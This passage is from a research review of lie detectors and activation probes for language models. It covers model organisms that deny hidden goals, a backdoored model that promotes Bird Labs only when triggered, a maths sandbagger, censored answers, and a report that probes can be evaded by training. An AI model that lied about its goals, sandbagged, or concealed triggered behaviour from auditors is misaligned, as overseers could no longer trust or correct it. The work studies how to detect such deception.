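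Comparing model organisms could help decide between these explanations. If reflexes are the problem, the probe should do better on models that use their hidden belief more consistently in unfamiliar tasks. Repeating the prompted comparison for the other behaviours would also be worthwhile, since this one covers only one secret in one base model.

A lie detector could fail even on a model that is clearly lying, if the model's lies have no common internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often sets up the same kind of attack. The program need not contain any feature for that attack, because its search may produce each move separately. They don't expect language models to work exactly this way, but a regular pattern in behaviour doesn't guarantee a corresponding direction in the activations.

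### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Other attempts to build lie detectors also had trouble with new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used for training, but on other kinds it was only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting sandbagging.

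Hopkins and colleagues think that some of the answers they labelled as lies may have been reflexes, or cases where the prompt changed the model's belief. They also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In one of their tests, a star next to an option led the model to choose it, and the model justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, asking the model about that influence can't reveal a lie.

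EleutherAI was one of 19 teams in the lie-detection contest, which Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held in July 2026. The did-you-lie probe, one of the baselines, had an average AUROC of 0.565 over three model families and two datasets, with a range of 0.34 to 0.85. EleutherAI later tested five of its own linear probes on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each worked very well on some datasets but scored honest answers higher than lies on at least one. Defection probes had the same problem on some of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors.

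EleutherAI also found that a judge can seem to detect lies from text that contains no evidence of them. The group showed judges 120 trivia questions, each with the same reply from a model, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for half of the questions, which the model could answer. Three judges still separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because they tended to be able to answer the same questions as the model. This shortcut wouldn't work on Cooney's organisms, because a judge has no independent information about what another model secretly believes about its user.

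### What a lie detector would be good for

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many when developers examine a model for unwanted goals. A moderate signal is enough, even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a certain goal.

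Developers could settle for the weak hope because they ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model could also pursue a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it, and no lie detector would find that goal. The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goal in many situations to follow a consistent plan. A single harmful action could be a mistake, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

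Current detectors are far from the strong hope. Suppose a model's denial is equally likely to be a lie or the truth, and the detector is wrong equally often in both cases. If the detector has balanced accuracy b and doesn't flag the denial, the chance that the denial is a lie is 1 − b. The did-you-lie probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies, so that chance is 35%. Lowering it to 5% would take a balanced accuracy of 0.95. Asking more questions would help only to the extent that the detector's errors on them are independent, which is unlikely within one model.

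Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot fulfil the strong hope but that the weak one remains plausible. They expected improvement from probes that read several layers and from training on a wider range of examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since obtained much better results on most of the same model organisms.

These tests are also biased, because researchers can label a denial as a lie only after showing that the model believes the opposite. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already caught. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that researchers can train models so that activation probes stop working, and Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained this way.

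Smith and colleagues propose a test that would avoid labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models, only one of them with a lie detector, would play a game that rewards bluffing. If the model with the detector won clearly more than half of the games, the detector would be providing useful information. But current models may struggle to bluff without first writing out their reasoning, and a model that could read its opponent's reasoning would hardly need a detector.

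## Falsehood probes on hidden goals and political censorship

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to improve on Cooney's lie detectors by using more varied training examples and probes that read several layers. On seven of the same model organisms and one new one, their probes distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.91. But on the new model, whose goal depends on the prompt, the probes flagged almost nothing when the goal was switched off.

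### Learning from falsehoods that a transcript reveals

Like Cooney's team, Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever it intends. They call these knowing falsehoods, and accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that the model has received.
- The model says it when asked neutrally, and says the opposite only under some pressure or incentive.
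- The model has done well in training that required it to learn that the statement is true.

A knowing falsehood is contextual if it contradicts evidence in the conversation, and anyone can label it by reading the transcript. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, because labelling them takes some knowledge of the model. Denying a hidden goal is introspective, since the same words would be true from a model without the goal.

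Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so the team trained on those and tested on introspective ones. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, exactly half of which end in a falsehood. In most transcripts, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?", and the assistant replies. The reply "Yes, I was being straight with you." is honest only if the first answer was true, so a probe has to use the earlier conversation to label it.

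The transcripts cover medical exam questions, how-to instructions with corrupted steps, misreported tool results and many other subjects. Some come from the game Among Us, where the system prompt gives a player the secret role of impostor. Another 6,482 begin with answers from backdoored models, which answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt opens with a certain kind of phrase, such as a male first name.

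The probed models don't have this backdoor and only read the resulting text. Other models wrote most of the transcripts, with versions of Gemma 3 27B writing 47% of the final replies. The probes therefore learn mainly from a model's activations as it reads falsehoods attributed to an assistant, and only rarely from falsehoods it wrote itself.

### Four probes and one follow-up question

The simplest of the team's four probes, the linear ensemble, averages the results of six linear probes, each reading the last token at a different layer. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads the same six layers at every token of the final question and answer. For the models in the hidden-goal test, the linear ensemble has about 31,000 parameters and the axial probe has 7.6 million.

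At test time, the team deletes the model's written reasoning, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the reply. They do this once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract the two probe scores:

contrast = s(transcript + "Yes.") − s(transcript + "No.")

After a lie, "Yes." is another falsehood and "No." is an honest admission, so the contrast should be high. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score also removes any effect of the topic that shifts both equally. Suppose a lie about a neutral topic scores 2 with "Yes." and −2 with "No.", while an honest answer about a suspicious-sounding topic scores 3 and 7. The "Yes." scores alone would make the honest answer look more like a lie. The contrasts are 4 and −4, so the lie correctly ranks higher.

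The team compared the probes with a much simpler score that needs no training, the model's own preference between the two replies:

self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

This can work even if the model always answers that it was truthful. For example, if it gives "No" a probability of 10% after lies and 1% after honest answers, it will nearly always output "Yes", but the scores of −2.2 and −4.6 separate the two cases perfectly.

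### The same denial from different models

All eight organisms are versions of Qwen3.6 27B. Seven are the ones Cooney and colleagues trained to deny a hidden behaviour. The eighth secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs, which rents out GPUs, the chips used to run AI models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own hidden goal and about the goals of the others. For example, the invented-citations model is lying when it denies making up references, but telling the truth when it denies assuming the user's gender. The team removed 153 of 700 questions because they were too general or touched on more than one goal, which would have put lies among the supposedly honest answers. As in Cooney's tests, they kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden goal, although they left that reasoning out of the probes' input.

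For each model, the table gives the AUROC of three methods and the share of lies that the axial probe catches when it flags at most 2% of honest answers:

| Hidden goal or belief | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Self-report | Lies caught by the axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids increasing animal suffering | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
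| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Believes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Believes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% |

The axial probe's extra complexity adds very little here. Its median is only 0.01 above the linear ensemble's, and it does clearly worse on the model that believes the user is female. The other two probes have medians of 0.89 and 0.90.

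An AUROC of 0.91 also leaves many lies undetected at a strict threshold. If the scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, their means are 1.9 standard deviations apart. A threshold that only 2% of honest answers exceed lies 2.05 standard deviations above the honest mean, so it catches

Φ(1.90 − 2.05) ≈ 44%

of the lies, close to the 40% that the team measured. They set these thresholds using honest answers from the same model, which an auditor would not have for a model with an unknown goal.

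The lies and the honest answers in the table also respond to different questions, so a probe could score somewhat better by reacting to the subject of the question. The team avoided this problem in one comparison by asking two models about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. The axial probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the true denials. The lying model promotes Bird Labs, the easiest of the eight, so the result may not hold for the others.

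### Asking works about as well as probing

Self-report did as well as the axial probe overall, and much better on the two gender models. The follow-up question may explain much of both methods' performance, because it makes the model evaluate whether its previous answer was true. A probe that reads the end of the reply could then mostly detect which reply the model was inclined to give.

Asking had failed completely on Anthropic's sleeper agent. But that model reasoned before it replied and usually planned its denial in the reasoning, whereas Hollinsworth's team switched off reasoning for the follow-up question. Their question also came after the lie and didn't mention the hidden goal, so the models' training in denial may have covered it less well.

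A model could probably learn to give "No" the same low probability after lies as after honest answers. Self-report would then fail, but the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would still work. If probes have any advantage over asking the model, it would have to be in models like this.

Each method caught some lies that the other missed. At the 2% threshold, the axial probe caught 42% of the lies from the model that praises Anthropic researchers, while self-report caught 7%. For the model that promotes itself, the probe caught 17% and self-report caught 43%. Using both might catch more lies than using either alone.

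### Why the scores are higher than before

On the seven models that both teams tested, Cooney's best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75. For a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the follow-up question and kept the written reasoning in the transcript. Their axial probe then had a median of 0.94. It did better on the gender models (0.95 against about 0.83) and on the group that includes the citation and self-promotion models (0.91 against about 0.74). It did slightly worse on the maths sandbagger (0.70 against about 0.74).

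The probe's architecture explains a large part of this gap. When the team replaced the axial probe with a single-layer linear probe that read only the last token of the answer, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers it used. The simpler probe accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst.

The follow-up question, which the linear ensemble had and this single-layer probe lacked, may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that complex probes hardly help. Without the question, information about the lie may be spread over the tokens of a long denial, which gives an advantage to a probe that reads many tokens. The question probably gathers that information near the reply, where a linear probe can read it.

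Other differences, which the team didn't test separately, could explain the rest of the gap, at most about 0.11. Cooney's probe was trained only on questions about which country a city is in, and Cooney's results also include models based on the older Qwen3.5. The written reasoning, which states the hidden goal, could also have helped the axial probe, but it is probably not the main factor because the median over the same seven models is still 0.90 when the team removes the reasoning and adds the follow-up question.

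### A hidden goal with a trigger

The Bird Labs model is the closest of the eight to a backdoored model. Its system prompt ends with a line that identifies the user as an enterprise or free customer. When enterprise customers ask about GPUs, the model steers them towards renting from Bird Labs, and it denies doing so when asked. For free users, it behaves like the original Qwen model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the new model to imitate a prompted Qwen model, the teacher. When the customer was an enterprise, the teacher's prompt also described the goal and told it to deny having one. The new model's prompt contained only the customer line, and it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token of the reasoning and the answer. For free users, the two prompts were identical and contained no goal, so the training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

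On new questions about GPUs, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free users. In backdoor terms, that is a 99% attack success rate and a 0% false trigger rate. The model denied having the goal in every interrogation the team counted, with both enterprise and free users.

For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated these denials from the model's honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. It can't have done so by detecting the word "enterprise", because that word also appears in the prompt for the honest answers. Many tests of defection probes lack this control, because their trigger appears only in the prompts that lead to bad behaviour.

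For free users, the AUROC fell to 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at a threshold that also flags about 2% of honest answers, so it did no better than chance at that threshold. In one example, the team asked the model whether it was supposed to mention a particular company in its infrastructure advice. The model said no to both enterprise and free users. The denial scored +7.5 for the enterprise customer and −14.3 for the free user. The second score is ordinary for an honest answer.

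The researchers suggest that the model has two personas, characters it adopts in different contexts, and that only the enterprise persona has the goal. The free persona might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial is true and the probe is right not to flag it. The model's written reasoning in the example fits this reading. With an enterprise customer it mentions the goal and the need to hide it, but with a free user it mentions neither.

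Two details suggest that the separation between the personas may be incomplete. The teacher revealed the goal when a user gave a certain password, and the free persona did so too in one of 100 attempts, reciting the Bird Labs instructions. The AUROC of 0.745 is also well above the 0.5 expected if all the free persona's denials were equally true. A trace of the goal could raise the scores, but so could the subject, since the questions about Bird Labs differ from those about other goals. Asking the original Qwen model the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. If its denials about GPU companies also scored higher than its other denials, the subject would explain the difference.

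### What this means for an audit without the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would mostly be questioning the persona without the goal. Suppose one audit conversation in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the probe flags 94% of lies and 2% of honest answers. In 1,000 conversations, the auditor would see about 20 false alarms and, on average, slightly less than one correct alarm. Asking more questions without the trigger would only add false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that auditing a model with probes before release will remain limited until researchers understand these personas better.

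Anthropic's defection probes have a similar limitation, because even a perfect probe should give a clean prompt a low score. The Bird Labs model shows that a model can lack knowledge of its hidden goal when it isn't pursuing it, so lie detectors may not fulfill the hope that a direct question could reveal the goal in any context.

It doesn't show that the hope is wrong for every hidden goal. The free persona was explicitly trained to reason and answer like a model without a goal. A deceptively aligned model of the kind Hubinger describes would behave well during testing because of its goal, so it would presumably have to represent that goal while the auditor was questioning it. The Bird Labs model is a better stand-in for a model whose goal stays inactive until something in the context triggers it. Nobody yet knows which kind is more likely to arise by itself.

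### The maths sandbagger

The axial probe did worst on the maths sandbagger, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model may not believe it has the hidden behaviour when it denies it. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is "trained to underperform", whereas the gender models write that they know the user's gender. The maths sandbagger might be repeating a description of itself that it doesn't represent as true.

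As a second check, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They gave it the activations from the denial and asked whether the assistant had been truthful. The sandbagger was also the hardest of the eight models for the oracle, which detected only 6% of its lies at the 2% threshold. But the oracle's AUROC was 0.80, well above the probe's 0.63. The activations therefore contain some information about the lies that the probe missed, so the model's beliefs can't fully explain the probe's poor result.

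The researchers then put an example of the behaviour into the conversation. They asked the sandbagger a maths question, let it answer wrongly, and only then asked about its hidden goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93. Similar examples raised the scores of the other seven models by less. The researchers think the model now believes it has the hidden behaviour, so its denial is a lie the probe can detect.

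Their comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a probe trained on conversations with earlier false answers is just reacting to the bad maths. The conversations with lies contained a wrong answer to a maths question, while those with honest denials contained a question from another model's area, such as AI safety, which the sandbagger has no reason to answer wrongly. The falsehood is also partly contextual, because the transcript contains evidence against the denial. A better control would show the same wrong answer and then ask about a goal that the model doesn't have. If the probe flagged that honest denial too, it would be detecting the earlier mistake.

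The belief could still depend on context. The sandbagger did reason about underperforming when Cooney's team gave it unfamiliar maths questions. It may therefore be like the Bird Labs model, and maths questions may bring out a belief that a conversation about hidden goals doesn't.

### Beliefs that no researcher planted

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on ordinary models with no planted goal. In one test, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a note that the answer key marked a different option as correct. On a question about Palaeolithic tools, Qwen3.5 397B always chose C without the note, but when told that the key marked D, it argued for D as if on the merits and didn't mention the key.

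The team asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and compared cases where it would not have with cases where the key agreed with the model's own choice. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and self-report both had AUROCs near 1.

Here the axial probe was clearly more useful than the linear ensemble at a fixed threshold. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of honest transcripts in the training data, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies, with at most 7% false alarms, in every model except Qwen3.5 2B and Nemotron-3 Nano. The linear ensemble caught at most 42% of the lies when the team removed the written reasoning.

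Political censorship is the closest case to a hidden disposition that researchers did not plant. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or the detentions in Xinjiang, and may deny well-documented events. The team put 90 open-ended questions on such subjects to five Qwen3.5 models and the much larger Kimi K3. A language model from a different developer rated each answer from 0 (fully truthful) to 100 (maximally deceptive).

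All four probes separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, a 2-billion-parameter model where they reached only 0.61 to 0.80. Self-report scored 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, so the probes did add something there, but self-report was already perfect on Kimi K3.

High AUROCs again did not guarantee a usable threshold. With the threshold from the training data, the axial probe flagged every deceptive answer from Kimi K3 and no truthful one, but the linear ensemble flagged only 17% of the deceptive answers.

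The test used only answers rated above 90 or below 10, which made it easier. This excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so differences in topic may have helped the probes, although the contrast score should reduce that effect. Comparing truthful and deceptive answers to the same question would be a stricter test.

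### How censorship resembles a hidden goal

Censorship has several features that the planted organisms lack. It developed while companies were training models for general use, and no researcher designed it to be detectable or supplied reasoning about how to lie. It affects only some topics, as a hidden goal might, and the models don't normally disclose it. The high scores also show that a probe can detect misbehaviour that researchers didn't plant, which the defection probe didn't do on Wen's models. The main difference may be that Wen's reading models often lacked the information needed to identify their answers as wrong, whereas the censored models seem to have information that they leave out of their answers. They sometimes answer truthfully, and when asked whether they were truthful, most are more inclined to answer "No" after a deceptive answer than after an honest one.

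But censorship is unplanted only in the sense that the researchers didn't put it there. Developers may have trained it deliberately, or it may come from censored training data. Either way, it can be a learned response to certain topics, without any objective that the model pursues across tasks. Because the censorship is well known, the team also knew which questions to ask and what a truthful answer would contain, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not.

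The falsehoods also differ in kind. A censored answer is false about the world, like the trivia and history errors in the training set, so a general falsehood probe has a good chance of catching it. When a model denies having a hidden goal, it says something false only about itself, and the probes did less well on these denials, with AUROCs from 0.63 to almost 1. A model with a hidden goal may not need to say anything false until somebody asks about the goal. The Bird Labs model can recommend its company without saying anything untrue, and Hollinsworth's probes are not meant to detect misleading but true statements.
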